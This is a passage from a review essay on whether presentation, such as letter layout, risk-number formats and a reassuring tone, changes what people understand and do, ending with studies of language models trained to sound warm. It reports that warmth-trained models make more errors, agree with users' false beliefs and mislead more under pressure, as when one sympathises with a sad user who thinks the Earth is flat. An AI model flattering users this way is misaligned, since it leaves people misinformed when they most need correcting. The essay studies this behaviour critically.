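This is positive only when p is above about 75%. Current models easily exceed that on many routine questions, so highlights could raise the total number of correct judgements. But people check answers mainly to catch the wrong ones, and accepting a wrong answer often does more harm than doubting a right one. The threshold is also rough, because students varied so much that the gain on correct answers could easily be due to chance. The loss on wrong answers is harder to attribute to chance.

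### Letters that people act on

All these studies measured understanding or judgement. Public agencies can go further and count what people do after they read a letter.

In New York City, a person who receives a summons for a low-level offence and misses the court date faces an arrest warrant. The city's old form put the court date and location near the bottom and the warrant warning on the back. A new form moved the date and location to the top, put the warning on the front in bold, and had a title that made clear the person had to appear in court. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, estimated that the redesign reduced missed court dates by about 13%.

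The city didn't randomise the forms, so the researchers compared summonses that officers issued just before and just after switching to the new form. This is weaker than a randomised trial, but recipients had no say in when an officer switched. The study is some of the best evidence that layout can help readers, because most of the information was already on the old form and the outcome matters a great deal to recipients.

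An agency might conclude that its letters should be short, colourful and friendly. Most experts would agree. In Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues (2023), in *The Formality Effect*, more than 84% of 351 researchers and practitioners predicted that informal government letters would get more people to act than formal ones. Three randomised field experiments in the United States found the opposite:

| Request | Letters sent | Difference between the letters | Response to informal letter | Response to formal letter |
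|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register as a local, minority-owned or woman-owned business | 10,000 | Wording, length and design | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| Join a city ambulance scheme | 35,172 | Mostly design | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Visit a website about a tax credit | 20,000 | Design only | 2.8% | 3.6% |

The formal letters were plain black text on white, and the informal ones used colour, boxes and sometimes pictures. In the business experiment, the informal letter was also half as long and easier to read, but it still did worse. The tax-credit experiment is the most informative about presentation because its letters had identical wording.

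To find out why, Linos and colleagues showed the letters to 1,189 people online. Comprehension was about the same, at 95.2% for the formal letters and 93.7% for the informal ones, but scores that high leave little room for a difference, so the comparison would have missed a modest gain. The formal design raised the share of people who thought the letter came from the government by 21 points, from 52% with the informal design. People also found the formal letters more credible and were less inclined to suspect a scam.

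Layout can therefore change behaviour by affecting whether readers trust a letter, as well as whether they understand it. This helps the reader when the letter really is from the government and the action it requests is good for her. For example, a sober design helps keep her from throwing away a genuine offer of money because it looks like an advertisement. But a fraudster can also use black text and a standard typeface. Higher enrolment in the ambulance scheme, which cost less than $5 a month, benefited residents only if membership was worth the price to them.

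Getting more people to respond to a letter does not always improve their outcomes. The formal tax-credit letter brought more people to the website, but none of the letters in the wider set of experiments meaningfully increased the number who claimed the credit, which is what matters most to a low-income household.

### The same sentences in a different order

Few experiments on layout keep every word the same. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026) did, changing only the order of six short sentences. The sentences explained why someone might like a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop or a concert, and covered topics such as price, travel and availability. No language model wrote or reworded them.

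The 122 participants had earlier written down how they understood four other offers, such as a phone plan. A program used this writing to estimate which kinds of information each person emphasised, and ordered the new sentences based on that estimate. Each participant then read four explanations: one ordered using their own writing, one using another participant's, one using the average of everyone else's, and one ordered by a language model using the participant's own profile. They answered two questions about each explanation from memory.

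People got 86.5% of answers right with their own order, 73.0% with the language model's, 66.0% with another participant's and 63.9% with the average order. If these figures hold up, no single layout suits everyone, because the average order did no better than another participant's.

The effect is surprisingly large, though. Rearranging six sentences produced a gain of about 20 points, roughly five times the gain in Google's trial from rewriting whole passages in plainer words. Each participant answered only two questions in each condition, and the questions tested short-term memory as well as understanding. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone bases a product on the result.

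### Diagrams, steps and code

Language models often show the reasoning behind an answer, but a long block of reasoning is tedious to check, so several teams have tried other formats. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates looked for mistakes in a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers randomly assigned each student to plain text or to one of three interactive formats, which showed the steps as colour-coded text, simple code or a diagram.

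Students judged 73.5% of solutions correctly with plain text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with the interactive formats. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because nine in ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution incorrect would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The results for finding the faulty step are more convincing, since marking everything incorrect doesn't help with that. Students found it 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the diagram.

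Even this result needs caution, because the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time taken, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of them. The interactive formats also added a summary of the problem beside the solution, so it isn't clear how much the diagram contributed.

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people the same model reasoning either as a diagram of linked claims or as text with headings and bullet points. Participants answered a puzzle, saw the reasoning, and could then change their answer. The reasoning was wrong in five of the 15 puzzles.

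For logic puzzles in words, people with the diagram followed wrong reasoning less often, by 14 percentage points overall and 20 on the hard puzzles. For puzzles about visual patterns, the diagram made things worse. People were 23 points less likely to replace the model's wrong answer with the right one, and they also rejected more correct reasoning. (In each case they were less satisfied with the format that worked better.)

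Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well the diagram fits the task. In a logic puzzle, each link in the diagram stands for an inference that the reader can check. In a visual puzzle, the reader has to compare shapes in the picture, and a diagram made of words gives her more to keep in mind as she does so. Many participants asked for marks on the picture itself. Fit to the task seems a better guide for designers than a general preference for diagrams or text, though the evidence comes from two kinds of puzzle.

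A new format sometimes makes no measurable difference. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), 41.7% of people's predictions were correct when they had only structured data, and 39.2% were correct when they also had a prose narrative of the same data. These results are too uncertain to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. People who had all the material were clearly more confident than those who had none of it, even when their predictions were wrong.

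The evidence is weakest where formats seem to make no difference to comprehension. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 18 student volunteers to find the central step in several models' reasoning and the point where competing answers diverged. Students were right 82% of the time with either a diagram or a tally of votes accompanied by the 12 raw chains of reasoning behind it, and 79% of the time with a transcript of models debating. They took a median of 3.4 minutes with the diagram, 4.4 with the transcript and 5.1 with the tally.

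With 18 people and 36 explanations in each format, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 points. The diagram showed only the best-supported reasoning for each of two answers, while the tally came with everything the models had written, so students may have finished sooner with the diagram because they had less to read. The time saved would still help a busy reader, but the experiment can't show that layout caused it, or that layout has no effect on understanding.

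## Does the format of a number change how well people judge risk?

Plainer wording or a new layout usually changes the content slightly, which makes the effect of presentation hard to isolate. Numbers allow a cleaner test because the same risk can be written in different formats, such as "1%" and "10 in 1,000".

### A positive test result

Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test detects 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 9% of those who don't (its false-positive rate). If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have the disease?

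It is tempting to say 90%, but that is the chance of a positive result if she is ill. The chance that she is ill, given a positive result, comes from Bayes' rule:

P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) / [P(positive | ill) × P(ill) + P(positive | healthy) × P(healthy)]

With the numbers filled in, this is

(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

So she has about a 9% chance of being ill. Here are the same facts as counts:

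- Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill.
- Of those 10, 9 test positive.
- Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 also test positive.

That makes about 98 positive results, of which 9 belong to people who are ill, or about 9%.

Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies because they resemble what a doctor would see by following one group of patients and noting who falls ill and who tests positive. They reduce the arithmetic to one addition and one division. They also include the base rate, which is the share of people who are ill to begin with. The 10 in "9 of the 10 ill people" already reflects how rare the disease is, whereas "90% of ill people" would be just as true if half the population had it.

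Replacing percentages with counts does not always do this. "90 out of 100 ill people and 9 out of 100 healthy people" uses whole numbers, but each 100 is a different group, so the reader still has to factor in the base rate.

### How many people get it right

Many more people solve Bayesian reasoning problems when they see natural frequencies instead of probabilities, though most still fail. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs of 35 papers with 9,611 participants. For a basic version of the task, without pictures or practice, the meta-analysis estimates that about 4% of people succeed with probabilities (95% interval 1% to 14%) and about 24% with natural frequencies (95% interval 13% to 40%).

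The studies also usually counted an answer as correct only if it was exact or within a few points. A patient who answers 20% in the example above would count as wrong, even though she has understood that she is probably healthy. McDowell and Jacobs also mention research in which people's calculation errors did not predict how well they chose between two tests. So the meta-analysis is strong evidence that format affects calculation, but weaker evidence that it affects decisions.

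Pictures help with both formats. In the experiment reported in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, some people saw only text and others saw a tree diagram, in which each group branches into smaller ones. The share of correct answers was:

| Format | Text only | Tree diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 6% | 22% |
| Natural frequencies | 42% | 60% |

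The few people who solved the problem from text with probabilities took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about three for those who solved it from a tree with natural frequencies.

Readers who struggle with numbers may benefit less. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those with good number skills. But in the studies from the meta-analysis that measured these skills, natural frequencies helped both groups, raising the share of correct answers from about 4% to 26% among people with weaker skills and from about 15% to 51% among those with stronger ones. Which group benefited more is unclear, because the stronger group gained more percentage points while the weaker group gained more in proportion. The estimates for the weaker group are also very imprecise.

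### Do counts help, or visible subsets?

Researchers have disagreed for about thirty years about why natural frequencies work. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, who started the debate in 1995, argued that people have always learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time, so human reasoning is better suited to counts than to probabilities. They compared the mind to a pocket calculator that can multiply but fails when given Roman numerals, because it works with Arabic ones.

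Supporters of the rival "nested sets" account think natural frequencies help because they make it obvious that the 9 people with positive tests are among the 10 who are ill, who are among the 1,000. Any format that made these subsets equally clear should work just as well, even if it didn't use counts.

One way to test the nested-sets explanation is to keep the subsets but describe one person's chances instead of counting people. For example, a woman has 10 chances in 1,000 of being ill, and 9 of those 10 come with a positive test. Girotto and Gonzalez found that people did about as well with chances as with natural frequencies, which supports the explanation. But when McDowell and Jacobs pooled three such studies, they estimated that people answered correctly 40% of the time with natural frequencies and 19% with chances. Three studies are too few to settle the question, and the estimate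 for chances could be far off.

The structure of the numbers probably accounts for most of the effect of format on how well people judge risk, and both camps accept that it matters. Thinking about people instead of chances may also help. The tree diagrams don't settle which account is right, because a probability tree shows the branches but readers still have to multiply along them.

Fenwick and colleagues suggest treating both accounts as descriptions of what helps beginners. They point out that people can learn to solve these problems in either format, and that mathematically trained people can do well even with probabilities, although their evidence for this last point includes an unpublished study of their own. The dispute matters little for someone writing a leaflet, since counts from a single group both show the subsets and reduce the arithmetic.

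### The drug facts box

A patient choosing a medicine needs to know how much it is likely to help and what harm it might do, which rarely requires Bayes' rule. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and H. Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth Medical School developed the drug facts box, a one-page table that gives the chance of each outcome with and without the drug.

*The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) includes a facts box for Abilify, a drug doctors can add to an antidepressant that isn't working well enough. Compared with a placebo, an extra 11% of patients on Abilify had a clinically important improvement, and an extra 21% developed akathisia, a severe restlessness. Magazine adverts for the drug listed akathisia among milder side effects such as headache and gave no figures for the benefit.

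In 2009 the team published two randomised trials of the box. Everyone saw adverts for two drugs. One group also saw the standard small-print summary, and the other saw drug facts boxes instead. The first trial, with 231 people, compared two heartburn drugs, one clearly better than the other. The second concerned drugs for heart disease, including a statin, which lowers cholesterol. Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, reports most of the results:

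| Result | Drug facts box | Standard summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Recognised that it was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Identified how much the statin reduced heart attacks | 72% | 9% |

Of those who saw the standard summary, 65% overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These effects are huge, but they come mostly from content rather than format. The standard materials did not include data on how well the drugs worked, so many people had to guess. The researchers describe the result similarly, and HCPLive quotes them as saying that "when given the data, most made the right choice". The choice was also hypothetical, and nobody took either drug as a result.

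A later trial with 2,944 people tested the number format. Schwartz and Woloshin report that percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better, so they dropped the frequencies from the box.

This does not contradict the research on screening tests, because the tasks are different. A reader of the box compares one percentage with another, which takes at most a subtraction. A second version of each number gives her more to read without saving her any work. Counts are most useful when a reader has to combine several numbers about overlapping groups, so a rule that every risk should appear as a count would be too simple.

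Another trial of the same size tested short explanations. Among people who read a note on the difference between drugs that improve a test result and drugs that improve health, 71% chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of people without the note. Here too, the gain came from extra information. Schwartz and Woloshin designed the box, ran the trials and declare a financial interest in Informulary, a company they co-founded, so independent replications would be valuable.

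### "Nearly half" of what?

One advert for Lipitor, a statin, claimed that the drug cut the risk of stroke by nearly half. According to Schwartz and Woloshin, the figures behind the claim were a 2.8% risk of stroke over four years without the drug and a 1.5% risk with it. A writer can describe the difference in two ways:

- Absolute risk reduction: 2.8% − 1.5% = 1.3 percentage points, or 13 fewer strokes per 1,000 people.
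- Relative risk reduction: 1.3 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 46%, or "nearly half".

Both are correct. Put another way, about 77 people would have to take the drug for four years to prevent one stroke (1 ÷ 0.013).

Readers can't tell from a relative reduction how much they stand to gain unless they also know the starting risk. A fall from 40% to 20% halves the risk, and so does a fall from 2 in a million to 1 in a million. A WNIN radio interview with Woloshin and Schwartz (2014) compares this to a half-price sale, which saves a shopper only a few cents on chewing gum.

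Schwartz and Woloshin cite several studies in which both patients and doctors overestimated a drug's benefit when they saw the relative reduction in risk without the starting risk. Leaving out the starting risk makes the drug more persuasive because its benefit is harder to understand.

Giving the benefit in one format and the harm in another can mislead readers further. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 2% to 1% and raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 2%. An advert could say that it halves heart attacks and causes serious bleeding in only one extra patient per 100. Both statements are true, but the benefit sounds much bigger than the harm, even though each risk changes by one percentage point.

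Part of the problem with "nearly half" is that the advert leaves out the starting risk. Graphs can exaggerate a benefit even when all the numbers are there. Two journal articles on Abilify used graphs that showed only 10 points of a 60-point depression scale. The drug's average advantage over placebo was about 3 points, which takes up 5% of the full scale but 30% of the shortened one. Schwartz and Woloshin did not test how readers interpreted these graphs, but a reader who judges by the gap between the lines rather than the axis labels will think the drug works far better than it does.

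### What "likely" means to different readers

Many writers describe risks as "likely" or "unlikely" instead of giving numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) summarises the research on this choice: people with weak number skills often misinterpret numerical probabilities and find words more intuitive, but readers differ widely in what they take the same word to mean, and experts and the public also interpret these words differently. If a doctor calls a side effect "unlikely" and means 5%, a patient who takes it to mean 30% may refuse a drug that would have helped her.

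Readers can also be unsure what a verbal label describes. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in Group 1, its category for things that can cause cancer. The category doesn't indicate how much they raise the risk. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues attribute much of the alarm that followed to the agency's failure to make this clear.

### How language models describe risk

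Companies increasingly use language models to explain the predictions of other software, such as a program that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. In a July 2026 study, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested whether nine language models could choose suitable words for such predictions.

Each model received 100 simulated estimates of a probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and had to choose two descriptions. The first rated how likely the event was, with seven options from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The second rated how certain the prediction was, with seven options from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". This second rating was about another program's prediction, not the model's confidence in its own answer. The likelihood, certainty and setting varied, with settings ranging from floods to restaurant recommendations.

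The main score, from 0 to 1, measures whether a model uses stronger words for higher values and penalizes leaving some of the seven words unused. On likelihood, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96. It always chose the same word for the same input, and its choices were on average only 8 percentage points from the values experts attach to those words. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to make events sound more likely than they were. Many of these were small models, so their results are weak evidence about the best current systems. GPT-5.4 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

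All nine models did badly on uncertainty. None scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. They mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how precise the prediction was. Giving them the key statistics, so that they didn't have to calculate them from the 100 estimates, did not help, so they seem to struggle with choosing the words rather than with the calculation.

These low scores probably exaggerate the problem. For an event with a probability near 50%, the estimates would mostly fall within about 14 percentage points of the centre in the least certain cases, and within about 3 in the most certain. "Completely uncertain" would describe neither well, yet the scoring penalised models that never used it. A model that used only two of the seven phrases could score no more than about 0.53, even if it always used them in the right order. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues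 measured certainty by the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. A user who is told "somewhat certain" for both a precise prediction and a rough one can't tell them apart.

The experiment limited the models to fixed lists of words and did not test whether anyone understood them. In an ordinary conversation, a model can write "unlikely, about 5 in 100", which is much harder to misinterpret. But Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened patient might therefore get a vaguer answer than a calm one asking about the same risk.

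## Does a warm or reassuring tone improve outcomes?

A reassuring sentence from a doctor can make an itch fade faster, but trials of warmer, more encouraging consultations have mostly found small benefits or none. The effect of tone is also harder to isolate than the effect of how a number is formatted, because a doctor who reassures a patient usually also gives her information, such as that she will soon be better.

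### Positive and uncertain consultations

K. B. Thomas, a general practitioner, reported the best-known experiment in *General practice consultations* (1987). His 200 patients had symptoms but no abnormal physical signs and no definite diagnosis. He randomly assigned each to a positive or a negative consultation, with or without treatment. In the positive consultations he gave a firm diagnosis and said the patient would soon be better. In the negative ones he said he could not be certain what was wrong, and if he prescribed something, he added that he wasn't sure it would work.

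Two weeks later, 64% of the patients who had a positive consultation were better, compared with 39% of those who had a negative one. Treatment seemed to make almost no difference, since 53% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients got better.

A serious weakness of the trial is that Thomas knew which kind of consultation each patient was getting. He may have unintentionally listened more closely in the positive ones. The patients had no physical signs to check, so the trial had to rely on their own reports of whether they felt better. Those who had a positive consultation were also more satisfied with it, and satisfied patients may be more willing to tell their doctor that they have recovered.

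Even without these problems, the result would be hard to attribute to tone. Patients in the positive group received a diagnosis and a forecast that the others did not. Thomas also had no neutral consultation for comparison, so some of the 25-point gap may exist because the negative consultations made people feel worse.

Knipschild and Arntz (2005), in *Pain patients in a randomized trial did not show a significant effect*, repeated the experiment with 128 patients and found no benefit. Half the patients got a clear diagnosis and heard that they would soon be better. The others heard that their doctor did not know exactly what was wrong and that they should come back if necessary. The hazard ratio is the rate of recovery in one group divided by the rate in the other, so 1 means no difference. It was 0.97, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.41.

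Thomas did not report a hazard ratio, but his percentages imply one if the ratio stayed constant over the two weeks:

ln(1 − 0.64) / ln(1 − 0.39) ≈ 2.1

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the numbers in brackets are the shares of patients who had not recovered. A ratio of 2.1 is far outside the later trial's interval, so that trial was not too small to detect an effect as large as Thomas's. It could have missed a modest effect, as Knipschild and Arntz acknowledge. Doctors followed the script exactly for only 78 patients, but the result for those patients was similar.

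The trials' results may differ because of what they told the group given the less reassuring consultation. In Knipschild and Arntz's trial, doctors told every patient that they probably had no serious disease. The researchers think this is mainly what people with symptoms want to know, and that many patients don't take in the rest. If they are right, telling patients they probably have no serious disease provides most of the benefit of reassurance, and a confident forecast adds little.

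### One sentence about an itch

*Physician Assurance Reduces Patient Symptoms in US Adults* (Leibowitz, Hardebeck and colleagues, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which a clinician pricked the forearms of 76 volunteers with histamine, which causes a mild allergic reaction. Three minutes later the clinician looked at each volunteer's arm. The clinician then told about half the volunteers, chosen at random, that "from this point forward your allergic reaction will start to diminish" and that the rash and irritation would go away. The clinician said nothing to the rest about their reaction.

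| Minutes after the prick | Average itch rating with reassurance | Average itch rating without | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20.2 | 28.7 | Yes |
| 12 | 16.0 | 22.7 | Yes |
| 15 | 11.9 | 16.6 | No |

The clinician learned which group a volunteer was in only just before speaking, and was not present when volunteers rated the itch. That makes the result more trustworthy than Thomas's, though the benefit was small and brief. Leibowitz and colleagues suspect that real patients would benefit more, because healthy volunteers with a harmless itch have little to worry about. This is possible, but a patient whose back still hurts after a month has good reason to stop believing the forecast.

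The experiment is better evidence about content than about tone. Only the reassured volunteers heard that a histamine reaction fades, a true and relevant fact that a clinician could also have delivered coldly.

### Expectation

The usual explanation for such results is expectation. A patient hears a forecast, believes it, and feels the symptom less, perhaps because she worries less and pays it less attention. Each step can fail, and Knipschild and Arntz suspect that many of their patients never took the forecast in. A patient who does may still not believe it.

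A doctor's manner could matter at the second step. Howe, Goyer and Crum tested this in 2017 with 164 volunteers. A clinician again caused an itchy reaction with histamine, then applied a cream with no active ingredient. Some volunteers heard that the cream would reduce the itching, and others heard that it would increase it. According to *Placebo and the law of identification*, the reaction was smaller in those who expected relief, and larger in those who expected more itching, than in people who received no cream.

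The clinician also separately varied warmth (showing personal interest and care) and competence (appearing efficient, knowledgeable and skilled). *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”* (Howe, Leibowitz and Crum, 2019) describes both as influencing how strongly people respond to a placebo.

Warmth may work largely by making a doctor's forecast more believable. If so, its effect would depend on what the doctor says, and it could even do harm when the forecast is gloomy. That would also make the effect of warmth hard to separate from that of content.

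NIVEL's *Good communication on the part of health care professionals* summarises a review of 51 studies, which found that telling patients to expect pain relief can reduce their pain slightly. The review's 14 studies of emotional care, such as an empathic manner, showed no direct effect on pain, although four showed a tendency towards a benefit.

### Teaching clinicians to be warmer

Most trials outside the laboratory train clinicians in empathy, or instruct them to show it, and then compare their patients with other patients. In *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations*, Smith, Bishop and colleagues (2020) examined seven such trials and found a pooled standardised difference of −0.18 (95% interval −0.32 to −0.03), where a negative number favours empathy. The average patient of a more empathic clinician therefore did better than about 57% of the other patients.

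| What the trial studied | Standardised difference |
|---|---|
| Sham acupuncture for irritable bowel syndrome | −0.52 |
| Satisfaction after seeing a general practitioner | −0.35 |
| Pain from osteoarthritis | −0.19 |
| Distress among cancer patients | −0.16 |
| Nursing staff with back pain | −0.13 |
| Anxiety before an anaesthetic | −0.02 |
| Real or sham acupuncture for pain | +0.16 |

The two largest effects are the least informative about tone. The trial of general practitioners measured satisfaction, which is a form of approval, so it does not show that anyone's health improved. *Putting the ‘Art’ Into the ‘Art of Medicine’* recounts that in the irritable bowel trial, a warm provider brought more relief than a "businesslike" one. But Smith and colleagues note that the comparison group's initial consultation lasted less than five minutes, so patients of the warm provider also got more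 time. The unweighted average of the other five trials is only about −0.07, which is a rough guide at best because the trials differ in size.

"Empathy" in these trials also covered much more than tone. Trainers most often taught clinicians to explain the treatment (five of the seven trials). They taught a friendly manner in four trials and reassurance in three. Any benefit to patients could have come from better explanations.

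An earlier review, *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* (Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2014), avoided some of these problems by excluding trials that measured only satisfaction and trials in which one group got longer appointments. It pooled 13 randomised trials with outcomes such as pain, blood pressure and weight loss, and found a standardised benefit of 0.11, which is smaller but probably not due to chance (p = 0.02).

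Even this estimate combines the effect of the relationship with that of other help. In eight of the 13 trials, patients in the improved group also received extras such as written advice or coaching, which leaves only five that Kelley and colleagues consider "pure" tests. They also point out that aspirin's effect on heart attacks is just 0.06 on the same scale, so a small average benefit can still be worthwhile. That is a fair point about size, but nobody can yet say that warmth itself causes the benefit, whereas aspirin is known to prevent heart attacks.

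### The TIP trial

*Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners* (Bishop, Becque and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a short online course could bring these benefits to ordinary general practice. The course taught practitioners to convey empathy and realistic optimism. The trial, called Talking in Primary Care (TIP), randomly assigned 53 practices in England and Wales to offer their staff the course or carry on as usual. It followed 233 practitioners and 1,682 patients for six months.

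The course did not improve patients' outcomes. Among the 806 patients with muscle or joint pain, average pain differed between the groups by 0.06 points, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.31. Enablement, a measure of how able patients feel to understand and cope with their health, did not clearly differ either, among these patients or the 876 who came about other problems.

This is strong evidence about the course but weaker evidence about tone. The course can help a patient only if it changes how the practitioner speaks, the patient notices, and the change affects her pain. Practitioners who took it felt more able to convey empathy and optimism, and still did after 34 weeks. But they may not have changed how they spoke to patients, and some were probably warm already.

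Suppose a warmer consultation lowered pain by one point, but the training course made only one consultation in ten warmer. Average pain would fall by 0.1 points, which is too small for the trial to detect. The experiments that found clear benefits mostly compared very different consultations, such as a positive one with a discouraging one. Usual care in British general practice is not deliberately cold, so training has less room to improve it.

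The result for training matters to a health service deciding whether to buy the course, but finding out whether tone matters would require recordings showing that the trained practitioners spoke differently. Bishop and colleagues found no evidence of harm and judge the course probably cost-effective. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the lack of improvement in any health outcome, unless the course is cheap enough for a tiny and uncertain benefit to justify it.

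### Two effects of making a model warmer

Developers of language models face a complication that doctors mostly don't. A doctor can decide to sound kinder while giving the same advice. A developer who trains a model to sound kinder may also change what it tells people. If Y is the average outcome for users, the total effect of the training splits into two parts:

Total effect = [Y(warm tone, old content) − Y(plain tone, old content)] + [Y(warm tone, new content) − Y(warm tone, old content)]

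The first bracket is the effect of tone on the listener, which the medical trials are meant to measure. The second is the effect of any change in what the model says, including new mistakes. The two effects can have opposite signs, so a warm model could comfort people and misinform them at the same time.

Most of the recent argument about warm models concerns accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported that training for warmth raised error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. They repeated this result in the version that *Nature* published in April 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

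The team began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five existing models on the rewrites and asked the original and warm models the same questions.

| Questions | Average increase in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
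|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Questions from a user who also expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| Questions from a user who also states a false belief | 11.0 |
| Questions from a user who does the latter and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

On plain questions, error rates rose by an average of 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between tasks and models. So "10 to 30 points" overstates the typical effect, and the larger figures must come from particular models and situations. The average increase is still substantial relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%.

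The warm models did worst when a user was sad or mistaken, which is when a person may most need a correction. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this from human writing, in which people often soften or hide the truth to be kind. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have softened some facts when it rewrote the replies, so that the models learned from altered content as well as a warmer tone. The team compared a random sample of 50 rewrites with the originals, enough to catch common errors but not rare ones.

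### Is warmth to blame, or the extra training?

Fine-tuning can make a model worse regardless of the tone of the training examples. To check whether this explained the warm models' errors, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. (The 2025 version of the paper tested only two this way.) The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher, and were consistently lower than the warm models'.

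This is decent evidence that the extra training alone didn't cause the loss of accuracy. However, learning a cold style, which is direct and concise, might improve accuracy enough to offset any damage from that training. The team also trained the cold version of GPT-4o with a lower learning rate than the warm version, so it may have changed less.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison in October. They rebuilt the set of conversations on a larger scale, with 15,870 in total, and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. If warmth causes the errors, models that learned from the original replies should stay accurate. They didn't. Averaged over the three models, accuracy changed as follows:

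| Test | Trained on original replies (percentage points) | Trained on warm replies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medical exam questions | −5.0 | −5.3 |

On these tests, warmth caused no additional damage on average. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to a mismatch between the training examples, which are long chats, and the tests, which are mostly single factual questions. The age of the chats may also matter, because training a newer model to imitate an old version of ChatGPT could make it less accurate.

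To test the mismatch explanation, they built a set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Models trained on warm answers to these examples lost almost no accuracy on the same three tests, with an average change of about half a point. So warmth training doesn't have to make a model worse at answering factual questions, at least when the examples suit the task.

However, the paper's title goes further than its results. One of the tests measures whether a model stays honest when a prompt pushes it to mislead. After warm training on the well-matched examples, the score fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. When the examples varied in tone, for instance firm for mistaken users and warm for distressed ones, all three models did better than with uniform warmth, scoring 42%, 51% and 62%. The test has only 125 questions and the scores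 fluctuate, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Instructing a model to be warm can also reduce its accuracy, even without extra training. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama the warmth instruction that Ibrahim's team had used, its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 55% to 43%. The same instruction raised its score in school mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt led the model to set out its reasoning more carefully. A mismatch in the training data can't explain either change. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that instructions reduced accuracy, though less than training did and less consistently.

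The reply is weakest on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Before any extra training, the three small models already gave the sycophantic answer at least 93% of the time on Shi and colleagues' test. The test therefore had almost no room to show one of Ibrahim and colleagues' main findings, that warmth makes sycophancy worse.

Model size could also explain part of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion parameters, while the cold comparison used models with at least 32 billion. Fine-tuning may erase more knowledge from smaller models. All these models are also much less capable than the best current ones. A convincing test would train large, recent models on warm, cold and unaltered replies, then ask them questions that include users' false beliefs.

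For now, the original replies in Shi and colleagues' experiment give good reason to doubt that warmth caused the whole 7-point average rise in errors. The evidence that warmth makes models less likely to correct people has held up better.

### Friend or therapist

Neither team measured the effect on the person reading the reply. That effect is hard to measure partly because telling a model to change its style also tends to change what it says.

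Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, showed this with 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. They had GPT-5.6 answer each post three times, with no special instruction, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two other models then rated the replies for soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's view of what happened or who was to blame).

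| Change from the default reply (standard deviations) | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
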